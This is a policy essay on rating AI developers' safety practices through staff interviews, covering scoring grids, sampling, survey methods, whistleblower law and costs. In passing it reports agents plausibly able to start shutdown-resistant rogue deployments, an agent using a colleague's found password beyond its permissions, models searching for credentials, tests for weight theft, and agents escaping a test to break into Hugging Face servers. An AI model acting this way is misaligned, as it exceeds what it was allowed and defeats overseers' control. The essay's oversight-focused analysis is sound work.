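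Good tests achieve little if nobody can act on the results. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they read don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The response to warning signs is a separate item because a company may give someone the power to stop a launch without agreeing on when to use it. According to the institute, xAI has no procedure linking a breach of a danger threshold to the decision to release.

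Companies can also weaken safety rules just when the rules start to constrain them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Revising a rule may be sensible, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening when companies don't publish a log of changes with reasons. If one company lowers its standards, others may also have grounds to follow. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, six companies indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk their models add relative to competitors' models. An interviewer could ask when a safety rule last changed and what else was happening that week.

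The case for monitoring agents comes from METR's assessment of the four companies. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by writing and running code. METR concluded that agents inside these companies in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made it highly robust against efforts to shut it down, but METR expected that to change as models improved.

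The list includes incident follow-up because studying small failures is the least harmful way to learn about large ones. It also includes emergency rehearsals because staff may discover only in a drill that an emergency switch doesn't work.

Security of weights matters partly because a thief who has the weights can run the model without its other safeguards, as Brundage and colleagues observe. They count at least two leading developers that have already lost research secrets to theft. Several other items depend on whether staff can object without being sidelined. A tester who expects to be sidelined for asking for another week will not ask, and the power to delay a launch will go unused.

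The staff and computing power a company assigns to safety show what it gives up for safety, but they are hard to compare across companies. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked in each safety team. Z.ai said more than ten, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers. A company could also raise its safety headcount by relabelling people. It is harder to fake an answer about which team got the computers the last time a safety team and a product team wanted the same ones.

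### A scale for authority to delay a release

The three scales that follow are illustrations. Nobody has tried them in a real interview, and the people and answers are fictional.

The interviewer opens with "How did the company decide to release its last model?" Possible follow-ups are:

- Who could have held it back?
- When did someone last ask for more time, and what happened?
- What would happen if the head of testing and the head of product disagreed the day before a launch?

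| Score | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1 | The people responsible for the launch decide. Testers send them results, but nobody else can hold a model back, or staff don't know who could. |
| 3 | A named person or committee outside the launch team can delay a release, and staff know who it is. Executives can overrule a delay without giving reasons. |
| 5 | A named person or committee outside the launch team can delay a release, and has done so when it was costly, such as when the company had announced a date. Executives who overrule a delay must give the board written reasons, which the testers also see. |

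Suppose a test engineer says that a safety committee signs off on every release. In March, the committee asked for another week because the hacking tests had crashed, and the company postponed the launch by six days, although the sales team had already told customers the date. In June, the committee asked for two more weeks, but the chief executive decided to launch on time with extra monitoring. The engineer never heard why.

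This answer scores a 3. The March delay was real and had a downside for the company, which is more than a 3 requires. But in June the committee asked for a longer delay and the chief executive overrode it, so its authority depends on his or her agreement. Another scorer might reasonably give a 4 for March. If many pairs of scorers split this way, the grid needs a line on how to score a company whose committee has both used its power to delay and been overridden.

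A company that has had no reason to delay a launch is harder to score because it can't describe a costly delay, but it should still be able to get a 5. The interviewer can ask for smaller cases, such as a feature that the committee held back or a test it insisted on repeating. If there are none over several launches, either the models were unusually safe or the company didn't check them carefully, and a 3 is the more cautious score.

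### A scale for incidents and near misses

A near miss is an event that could have done harm but didn't. The opening question is "Can you tell me about the last time a model did something that worried you?" The interviewer then asks:

- Whom did you tell, and how?
- What changed afterwards?
- How do you know that the change worked?
- Did other teams hear about it?

| Score | What the company does |
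|---|---|
| 1 | Staff fix the immediate problem and move on. Nobody keeps a record unless customers or journalists notice. |
| 3 | Staff record and investigate incidents that do harm, and a named person is responsible for the fix. They report near misses only if someone happens to think of it, and rarely check whether fixes worked. |
| 5 | Staff routinely report near misses as well as incidents, and don't expect blame for it. Investigators look for causes beyond one person's mistake, tell other teams what they found, and later test the fix. |

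An engineer says that in April she asked an agent to restart a failed job. It lacked permission, so it searched a shared folder, found a colleague's password and used it. Nothing broke. She posted a message in the security team's chat channel, and someone changed the password within the hour. She says nothing further was done. She has since heard that an agent on another team did the same thing in May, with a different password.

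This scores a 2. The engineer knew whom to tell and the security team acted quickly, so the company scores above a 1. But nobody recorded the event, asked why passwords were in a shared folder or told other teams, and the May incident followed. The story is invented, but the behaviour is plausible. Anthropic reports that versions of Mythos Preview without credentials for Slack or GitHub sometimes searched for them among the resources they could reach.

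The number of incidents should not affect the score. An engineer who can describe six near misses from the past month may work at a careless company or at one where people report everything. If an item rewarded a low count, staff would have a reason not to report incidents.

### A scale for checks before internal use

The interviewer opens with "How did you first get access to the newest model you use at work?" and continues with:

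- What had to happen before you could use it?
- What could it do on your computer on the first day?
- Did anyone get it earlier, and how?
- What did the tests find?

| Score | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Staff start using a new model as soon as it works. Safety tests come later, if the company decides to release it. |
| 3 | A safety team tests each major new model before most staff get it. The tests may cover an earlier version, or managers may grant exceptions that nobody records. |
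| 5 | Software blocks access until the safety team has recorded a pass for that version. Exceptions are rare and on record. Access then widens in steps while staff monitor the model's behaviour, and the team uses what they find to improve the next round of tests. |

An engineer says the new model was visible in his coding tool on a Monday, but he couldn't select it until Thursday, when a notice about a pending safety review disappeared. A colleague with an urgent project got it on Tuesday, after the safety team approved their request. For the first week, the model could read the company's code but not change it. The engineer doesn't know what the review found and hasn't heard of any changes to the tests since.

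This scores a 4. The block was real, the exception went through the safety team and left a record, and access widened in steps. A 5 requires the company to have learned from the first week of use, and there is no sign that it did. The engineer might not know, so the interviewer should ask someone who runs the tests the same question.

The three companies described at the start had the same written rule, but they would get different scores on this scale. The one whose software blocks access until the safety team records a pass would get at least a 4. The one that tests an earlier version would get a 3. The one where exceptions in chat messages have become the normal way to get access would get a 2, because most of its staff get access before the tests are done.

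Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview comes close to the top of this scale. The company used to let staff use a new model once tests during training suggested it was ready. For 24 hours, however, it limited Mythos Preview to a small testing group and kept it out of internal tools in which the model could act on its own. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. These included replaying a week of real coding requests from colleagues and checking whether the model would try to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed the results before lifting the restrictions. This is the company's own account, so an interviewer would still have to find out whether engineers remember it the same way.

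### Whether experts agree on best practice

In management, the case for a best practice rests partly on evidence that firms with higher scores perform better. There is no comparable evidence for AI developers, so for now the scale has to rely on expert judgment.

The most direct evidence of agreement comes from *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), for which Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts at AI companies, universities and non-profits. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks.) The 51 who replied rated 50 statements about what AI companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average rating was 1.39. A majority agreed with every statement but one, and 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, test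 for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits of their models. On average, the 25 respondents from AI companies were more supportive than those from universities and non-profits.

These figures overstate how much the experts agreed on. Schuett and colleagues suspect that respondents would have agreed less if the abstract statements had specified exactly how to carry out each practice, as a scoring grid must. Experts who all support assessing risks before deployment might still disagree about whether the assessment should take two days or two months, or whether a chief executive may overrule it. Schuett and colleagues also chose the experts themselves, mostly people with a record in AI safety and governance. They included few engineers from aviation or nuclear power, who might have questioned the list.

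*New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, gives a full list in order of agreement, which supports some of the twelve items better than others. Reporting accidents and near misses averaged 1.7, as did having a significant fraction of staff work on safety. Having and practising an emergency plan averaged 1.6, and so did pausing development when a model proves too dangerous. But nothing on the list directly covers drawing out a model's full abilities, protecting staff who object or resisting changes to the rules before a deadline.

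Among the items with a full scale above, support was weakest for the statement that companies should treat internal use like external release, including a risk assessment beforehand. It ranked 45th out of 50, with an average of 1.0. In 2023, using a model internally mostly meant asking it for help with code. Agents that can run programs on a company's own systems make internal use more dangerous, so experts today would probably rate the statement higher. The survey can't confirm that.

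In a more recent guide, published in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of AI developers examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance, whereas current outside assessments focus mostly on the models. Governance includes how the company decides to develop and release models, how it responds to incidents, how clearly it allocates responsibility, and its safety culture. In a moderately thorough audit, which would go further than current practice, auditors would read release checklists, records of decisions and logs of problems that staff raised with managers. They would also interview staff in several departments to learn how the company makes decisions "in practice vs. policy".

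The proposal has dozens of contributors from universities, think tanks and evaluation groups, who don't necessarily endorse all of it. It overlaps with most of the twelve items. Together with the survey, it is good evidence that these are sensible subjects to ask about. But neither source shows that the practice described under a score of 5 is safer than the one under a 3.

Before interviewing anyone, a rater could test whether experts agree on the order of the three descriptions for each item. The rater would give a panel of experts the descriptions in shuffled order, without scores, and ask each expert to rank them from least to most safe. If nearly all of them recover the intended order, the scale reflects a consensus. If a third of them rank the description scored 3 as safer than the one scored 5, the rater should rewrite the item or drop it. The panel should include safety engineers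 from other industries and staff from several AI developers, who may know that a practice that sounds good doesn't work.

### The paperwork objection

A company can have committees, logs and recorded sign-offs and still be dangerous. Formal procedures are easy for an interviewer to recognise, so a rating may reward companies for being bureaucratic. Brundage and colleagues similarly fear that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and warn that it is easy to audit whatever is most legible instead of what matters most for risk. Paperwork can even do harm if testers spend the last days before a launch filling in forms.

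The grid offers some protection, because none of the descriptions of a 5 gives credit for having a policy or a committee. A 5 depends on what happened the last time the procedure got in somebody's way, and whether anything changed as a result. A committee that approves everything would get no more than a 3 for authority to delay, even if it kept good minutes. An informal company could do well on some items if its engineers can describe how a worried colleague stopped a launch by going directly to the chief executive, but it would lose points wherever the arrangement depends on one person's goodwill.

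Procedures that staff take seriously can still miss the danger. Anthropic acknowledges that its 24-hour check of Mythos Preview didn't catch the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only after staff were using the model under monitoring. It says that these behaviours were rare and that the check did too little testing on the long tasks where the company feared them most. It adds that, because only a few testers had access, the model was used in fewer kinds of situation than it would be normally, and that the short window encouraged the team to look for blatant failures.

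On the scale above, this company would still deserve a high score. It held the model back, monitored it afterwards, found what the check had missed and plans to improve the check for future models. A company with no check and no monitoring would have run at least the same risk and might never have found out. But this company's score would also have been high during the weeks when the behaviour went undetected on its systems.

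So the reply works against empty procedures, but much less well against careful checks for the wrong thing. The score measures how carefully a company handles risk, not how much risk it creates. A developer with good practices and a very capable model may be more dangerous than a careless one whose model can't do much. Anyone who publishes such a rating should say this next to the scores, because readers will otherwise take a 4 to mean "safe".

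### Equal weights or a minimum score

The WMS loses little by weighting its items equally, because firms that do well on one management practice tend to do well on the rest. Nobody knows whether this is true of safety practices. If it isn't, a developer can have a good average score despite a serious weakness.

Suppose developer A scores 4 on eleven items and 1 on authority to delay a release, while developer B scores 3 on all twelve. A's average is (11 × 4 + 1)/12, or 3.75, and B's is 3. The average makes A look clearly better, even though nobody there can delay a release.

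An alternative is to name a few critical items and let the weakest of them limit the overall score:

overall score = the lower of (average of all items) and (lowest critical score + 1)

The critical items might be checks before internal use, authority to delay, response to warning signs and security of model weights. A's lowest critical score is 1, so its overall score falls to 2. B's lowest is 3, which caps its overall score at 4, so it keeps its average of 3 and moves ahead of A.

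Which ranking is better depends on how the practices work together. Sometimes every step has to succeed. To stop a dangerous model, for example, testers have to notice the danger, someone has to raise it, and someone has to have the power to act. Suppose these steps succeed 90%, 90% and 10% of the time at developer A, and 60% of the time each at developer B. A has the slightly higher average, 63% against 60%. But A stops the model only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%, of the time, while B stops it 0.6³, or about 22%, of the time. Ranking the developers by their lowest score instead of their average would correctly put B first.

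Other safeguards back each other up, so only one needs to work. If the same percentages are the chances that each of three independent checks catches a stolen password, all of A's checks miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 1%, of the time, and all of B's miss it 0.4³, or about 6%, of the time. A's weak check hardly matters, so a minimum score would penalize A unfairly. The scale should therefore treat as critical only the items that nothing else can replace, and authority to delay is the clearest example.

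A minimum score is also more sensitive to mistakes than an average. In an average of twelve items, scoring one item a point too low lowers the result by 0.08 points. If the lowest critical score alone decided the result, a company that deserved a 3 on all four critical items, but had a 20% chance of wrongly getting a 2 on each, would have a 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, chance of losing a whole point. The "+ 1" in the formula is there to absorb errors of this size. It would also help to require more than one interview before counting a low score on a critical item.

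The two methods also give companies different incentives. Under equal weights, A could make up for having no one with the authority to stop a launch by running more emergency drills, which take no power away from its executives. With a minimum score, A could not get above a 2 until it gave someone that authority.

It is probably best to publish all twelve scores and the plain average, with a warning beside the average of any company that scores below 3 on a critical item. Readers could then see A's 3.75 and the reason not to rely on it. They couldn't tell from a single capped number whether a company with a 2 is mediocre throughout or good at everything except one critical item. An insurer or regulator that needs a pass mark could still apply the cap, but would have to say which items it considers critical and why.

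## Interviewing staff at a handful of well-known companies

In the World Management Survey's double-blind interviews, managers don't know they are being scored and interviewers don't know how the firm performs. Nobody could arrange this at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anyone qualified to question their engineers about safety testing has been reading about both companies for years and may have former colleagues at each. The engineers would also know about the rating, because their employer would have to permit the interviews and the results would carry the company's name.

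The small number of AI developers is another difficulty. If the economists misjudge one furniture factory, the mistake barely changes an average over thousands of firms, and readers don't see that factory's score. With about ten AI developers, every mistake ends up in a named company's published rating. The economists can also call another furniture maker if one refuses to talk, but a study of AI developers can't replace Anthropic with another company.

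| What the WMS relies on | What would happen at an AI developer | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewers know nothing about the firm | They know its reputation | Other people score transcripts with the names removed |
| Managers don't know about the scoring | Staff know, and may want their company to do well | Questions about the most recent real case |
| Managers never see the scoring grid | The grid leaks after the first few interviews | Questions that change from one interview to the next |
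| The interviewer chooses whom to call | The press office offers a spokesperson | Random draws from staff lists, plus former staff |
| Errors average out over thousands of firms | About ten companies, each with a public score | Many interviews at each company |

### Choosing whom to interview

If 30% of a company's engineers got the last model before the safety team finished testing it, the press office could easily find ten who didn't. If the rater instead draws ten engineers at random, the chance of missing all the early users is only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

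To make such a draw, the rater needs a list of the staff whose work involves the twelve practices, showing each person's team. It is better to draw separately from each group, for example four people who build or use new models, three who test them, two who prepare launches and one who works on security. A single draw from the whole list might produce ten engineers and nobody who knows how the company controls access to model weights.

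The company shouldn't learn who took part. WMS response rates are usually between 40% and 50%, according to Scur and colleagues, so a rater who wants ten interviews might have to invite 25 people. The company may find out whom the rater invited, but it can't easily tell which ten accepted if the rater arranges the interviews privately and outside working hours.

Companies can still leave people they don't want interviewed off the list. The rater can look for gaps by comparing the list with the names on recent research papers and with online professional profiles, though these will miss many junior staff and contractors.

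Refusals are harder to deal with, because they can skew the sample even when staff are invited at random. Suppose 30% of staff are worried about how their company handles safety. If 60% of the contented staff accept an invitation but only 20% of the worried staff do, worried staff will make up 12.5% of those interviewed (0.3 × 0.2 out of 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6). The rater should at least publish each company's acceptance rate, since a rate of 15% at one company and 60% at another would make their scores hard to compare.

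Former staff can't lose their jobs for speaking candidly, and the rater can find them through public sources, so the company can't choose who is interviewed. But some left because they were unhappy, and what they remember may be out of date. The rater could limit interviews to people who left within the past year and ask them the same questions about specific events as current staff. Their scores should be reported separately, because averaging the two groups would hide disagreements. If both groups describe a product launch in much the same way, both accounts become more credible. If they differ, the rater should try to find out which is right.

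### Questions that are hard to rehearse

A company that wants a good rating will prepare its staff. It may brief them on the safety framework or circulate the questions that the first few interviewees remember. Open-ended questions become less informative once staff know which answers score well.

WMS interviewers already ask for real examples. Asking for the most recent one also stops the respondent from choosing a flattering case. For example, the interviewer can ask an engineer, "What was the last test that finished late, and what happened next?" and then ask who was in the meeting, what the tester wanted and when the launch took place.

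The most recent case may be unusual, however. If all ten respondents describe the same launch, the rater has ten accounts of one event and little evidence of what the company normally does. The interviewer should also ask about the case before that one, and about smaller cases from the respondent's own work.

Rotating the questions makes rehearsal more expensive. For authority to delay a release, the rater could write four openings:

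- How did the company decide to release its last model?
- When did a launch date last change?
- What was the last test that finished late?
- Who last told you that a model wasn't ready?

Each interview uses one of four openings, so an engineer who has heard about a colleague's interview has only a one-in-four chance of getting the same question. Some openings may draw out better answers than others, so the rater would have to try them all in pilot interviews and use each equally often at every company, so that no company gets more of the easy ones.

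Keeping the scoring grid itself secret makes little sense, because it would leak anyway and readers need it to understand what a 3 means. If companies respond by actually giving somebody the authority to delay a launch, that would be a good result.

### Scoring without the company's name

An interviewer who thinks xAI is careless may hear carelessness in an answer that would sound sensible coming from Anthropic. To prevent this, someone who took no part in the interviews can remove the names of companies, people and models from the transcripts, and two other people can then score each transcript independently.

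Some answers identify the company anyway. An engineer who describes a new model with alarming hacking skills and a 24-hour restriction on internal use is clearly talking about Anthropic and Mythos Preview. The rater can measure how often this happens by having scorers guess the company after scoring each transcript. With ten companies and equal numbers of transcripts, random guesses would be right about 10% of the time. If scorers are right 60% of the time, the blinding has failed for most transcripts, and the rater should report this.

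Removing names from the transcripts doesn't prevent bias during the interviews. An interviewer who expects trouble may press harder for failures and so record more of them. Requiring a minimum number of follow-up questions in every interview would reduce this difference. Having every interviewer question staff at every company would also help, because one person's suspicious manner would then affect all the companies, but this is hard to arrange when some staff prefer to speak Mandarin or French. Scorers can't ask follow-up questions, so a vague answer that the interviewer didn't pursue stays vague.

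### Short stories that reveal people's standards

Some useful questions require a judgment, such as how easily testers can get more time when they need it. Staff at different companies may mean different things by "easily", especially if they have worked at only one AI developer. Managers in the WMS had a similar problem when they rated their own firms.

Survey researchers correct for this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people or organisations that every respondent rates on the same scale as themselves or their own organisation. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues popularised the method in 2004. In one of their examples, respondents in China rated their own say in government higher than respondents in Mexico did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the same fictional people.

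A rater of AI developers could write three stories about a tester who asks for five more days before a launch:

- Low: her manager refuses and leaves her out of the next launch review.
- Middle: the launch team gives her two days.
- High: the company gives her all five, although it has already announced the date.

Here are invented ratings from two engineers, where 5 means that testers can get more time very easily.

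| | Own company | Low story | Middle story | High story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Engineer at B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Company B ranks above company A when the stories are used as a common standard, even though A has the higher raw rating, 4 against 3. A's engineer rates his company the same as the middle story, while B's engineer rates hers between the middle story and the high one.

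The correction works only if respondents understand the vignettes in the same way and apply the same standard to their own company as to the fictional one. A loyal engineer might judge the vignettes strictly and then give his employer a generous 5. Vignettes can therefore correct for honest differences in standards, but not for flattery. They are most useful for the few questions that ask for an opinion. When staff describe an event and someone else scores it, the scorers' standards need checking instead, and the rater can do this by mixing the same few practice transcripts into every scorer's pile.

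### Surveys that hide individual answers

An engineer who has broken a rule may not want to admit it, whatever the rater promises. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, lets people answer without revealing what they did. In a common version, a die roll sometimes determines the answer.

The question might be "In the past six months, have you used a new model at work before the safety team finished testing it?" Each respondent rolls a die that nobody else sees. On a 1 they answer yes, and on a 6 they answer no, whatever the truth. On any other number they answer truthfully. A yes might therefore only mean that the person rolled a 1.

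The rater can still estimate the share of staff who did it, p, because the die's behaviour is predictable:

share answering yes = 1/6 + (4/6)p

If 40 out of 100 respondents answer yes, then p = (0.40 − 0.167)/0.667, or 35%.

The die protects respondents but adds noise, so the 95% range around that 35% runs from about 21% to 49%. If 100 people all answered a direct question truthfully, the range would be about 26% to 44%. Randomised response would need about 240 people to match that precision. With ten respondents, the margin would be about 45 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be useful. The method therefore belongs in a short online survey of a few hundred staff per company, alongside the interviews.

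The protection is also incomplete. In this example, 73% of the people who answered yes had used a model early, compared with 35% of all staff. A manager who saw that someone had answered yes would have reason to suspect them, though not proof, so the survey should still be anonymous.

Some people won't follow the rules, either because they don't trust them or because they dislike saying yes when the truth is no. Widespread cheating can show up in the results. Even if nobody at a company had used a model early, about 17 of 100 respondents should roll a 1 and answer yes. Eight or fewer yeses would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred surveys, so a rater who saw that result would suspect that staff had decided to answer no, or that their managers had decided it for them.

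A list experiment does not need a die. Half the staff, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of staff have done the sensitive thing. This method is easier to explain than using a die but can be even less precise. With 50 people in each half and a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error is about 39 percentage points.

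### How many interviews are enough

If two interviews at an AI developer agree about as well as two at a WMS firm, with r = 0.5, the earlier formula for averages of several interviews, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, gives for ten:

(10 × 0.5)/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 5/5.5 = 0.91

Two separate sets of ten interviews would therefore rank the companies in much the same order. Reaching 0.95 would take 19 interviews, so the gains beyond ten are small.

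Measuring a single practice takes more interviews than measuring the overall average. WMS interviewers cover 18 practices in about 45 minutes, or two and a half minutes each. Questions about real cases, with follow-ups, might take ten minutes per practice, so an hour would cover six of the twelve. Ten interviews would then give five answers on each practice, with a reliability of about 0.83 if the reliability of a single answer is also 0.5. The average over all twelve practices would also be somewhat less reliable than 0.91, because each interviewee would be asked about only half of them.

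Even with a reliability of 0.91, average scores are too imprecise to rank companies that are close together. If the noise in a single interview has a variance of 0.5, the average of ten interviews has a standard error of √(0.5/10), or 0.22 points on the scale from 1 to 5. The gap between two companies then has a standard error of about 0.32, so only gaps above about 0.6 points are clearly larger than chance would produce. Ten interviews per company are enough to distinguish a score of 2.5 from 3.5, but distinguishing 3.0 from 3.3 would take more than 40 per company.

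### When a whole company gives the same flattering account

All of this assumes that the errors in different interviews are unrelated. But if a company coaches its staff beforehand, everyone's answers may score half a point higher, and averaging can't remove that shared error.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Each interview's score is the sum of three parts:

score = company's true standard + bias shared by its staff + noise in this interview

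In an illustrative case, true differences between companies have a variance of 0.5, bias shared across a company's interviews has a variance of 0.2, and noise in each interview has a variance of 0.5, with the three unrelated. Averaging ten interviews per company divides the noise variance by ten but leaves the other two unchanged, so the variance of the companies' averages is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5/10 = 0.75. A second set of ten interviews would repeat both the true differences and the bias, so the correlation between the two sets of averages would be 0.7/0.75, or about 0.93. But true differences would account for only 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67, of the variance in those averages.

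| Interviews per company | Agreement between two sets of interviews | Share of variance that is true difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Coaching makes the rating look more reliable. Without shared bias, agreement between ten interviews was 0.91, and true differences accounted for the same share of the variance. With the shared bias that coaching introduces, agreement rose to 0.93 but the share from true differences fell to 0.67. A rater who published only the agreement between interviews would present the effect of coaching as an improvement.

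Going from ten interviews to a hundred raises the true share by only four percentage points, and no number of interviews can raise it above 0.71 (0.5/0.7). With ten interviews, halving the variance of the shared bias to 0.1 would raise the true share to 0.77. Money for a bigger round is therefore better spent on evidence from sources other than coached staff, such as former employees and internal records.

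The figure of 0.2 is invented, and nobody knows the real one. It covers only differences in bias between companies, so the ranking would stay the same if every company's staff exaggerated equally. The model would understate the problem if the most careless companies coached their staff hardest, because the bias would then pull their scores up towards everyone else's and might even reverse the order. Even without coaching, staff who admire their chief executive, or who all fear losing their jobs, will err in the same direction.

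### What staff can safely say

Employment contracts usually forbid staff to reveal confidential information, and some companies have also asked staff to agree not to criticize them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

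In late 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it no longer uses such clauses except in mutual agreements, but that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures. It also answered that it fully protects staff who take serious concerns outside the company when internal channels fail. The question gave journalists and civil-society groups as examples of outsiders, but in a note on its answer OpenAI mentioned only government agencies that enforce the law, which do not include private raters.

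California's SB 53 wouldn't protect staff in most interviews of this kind. The text on FindLaw protects employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators or raters. It also applies only to "covered employees", whom Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only uses the company's newest model for coding would probably not qualify.

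Legal protection also depends on what the employee discloses. SB 53 protects information that an employee reasonably believes reveals a violation of the state's AI transparency law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A rater would want to know that staff had two days for a test that needed five, but that information may not fall into either category.

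California's new AI law gives real protection to the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law leaves out contractors, external auditors and many employees. Other California staff can rely on the state's general whistleblower law. However, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI is quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) as saying that existing law protects them only when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company.

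Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety organisations. There is a reasonable case for this, since an employee could otherwise give a model's design to any group that called itself a safety organisation. But without that protection, the staff a rater interviews would depend on their employer's permission to talk.

Proposed federal rules would help only a little. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken a law, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to a defence bill. Both would cover dangers far smaller than SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties, but a routine description of how a team tests models may reveal no danger and so go unprotected.

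According to the law journal eucrim, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from people with professional ties to providers of general-purpose models. Both were designed for reporting suspected violations to the authorities, not for surveying ordinary practice.

### The OpenAI dismissals

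In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit, to investigate, and gave METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, six days of access. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation.

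OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The company called the violations a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It later said that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It has not publicly described the violations in detail.

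The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

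Wang says that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and reported her mistake within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in how the story looks. But either version would worry an engineer who has just received a rater's invitation. If OpenAI is right, people with long experience working with outsiders repeatedly broke the rules on what they could share, and a novice might do so by accident in an hour. If the researchers are right, the company punished contact that it had previously encouraged. The researchers write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation,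 and that colleagues must now guess "where the line is".

Fear could distort a score in either direction. A frightened engineer may give the official account, which raises the score, or refuse to describe any real case, which lowers it on a grid that rewards concrete examples. The rater should record refusals separately and publish how many there were at each company.

A rater should get written permission from the company before inviting anyone. The letter should list which topics staff may discuss and which they may not, such as a model's design or the details of its theft protection. In it, the company should promise not to punish honest answers on the permitted topics or try to find out who gave them. The company could check the final report for trade secrets, but shouldn't see the transcripts. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety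 organisations, and such rules would cover much of what the letter needs to include. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

Even a good letter can't make the interviews completely safe. A company may break its promise, and a court may order the rater to hand over files. The rater can reduce the harm by destroying recordings and names after scoring, and by publishing no quotations, since colleagues may recognise the speaker's wording. But readers then can't check the scores.

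### The cost of one round and who could run it

A reasonable first round might include ten current and five former employees from each of ten companies, or 150 interviews. Five interviewers could each do three per company, though languages may require a different split. The budget below assumes a day's work costs $1,000, including overheads. The numbers of days are also guesses.

| Task | Days | Cost |
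|---|---|---|
| Writing and piloting the questions, grid and vignettes | 190 | $190,000 |
| Arranging and conducting interviews, two days each | 300 | $300,000 |
| Supervising and coaching the interviewers | 60 | $60,000 |
| Removing names from transcripts, half a day each | 75 | $75,000 |
| Two scorers per transcript, half a day each | 150 | $150,000 |
| Analysis, checks with companies and the report | 100 | $100,000 |
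| Lawyers | | $150,000 |
| Online survey, transcription and secure storage | | $50,000 |
| Total | 875 | $1,075,000 |

That is about $7,200 per interview, roughly fifteen times the cost of a WMS interview. The difference comes mostly from expert staff, lawyers and the separate scoring. At $1,500 a day, the total would be about $1.5 million. Having a single supervisor follows the WMS practice of one for every five interviewers.

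Bloom and colleagues say that a WMS wave takes about four months from scratch, including ten weeks of interviews. Here the interviews would take about 12 weeks, and negotiating permission with ten legal departments could easily take longer than that, so a year is more realistic. The burden on each company would be small, at about ten hours of interviews and a short survey.

The same team should rate every company, because different raters would probably record similar practices differently, as ESG raters do. This is a reason not to leave the job to the companies' own auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors may get good access, but if each company picks and pays its own, their findings will be hard to compare and they will have an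 incentive to please the company that hired them.

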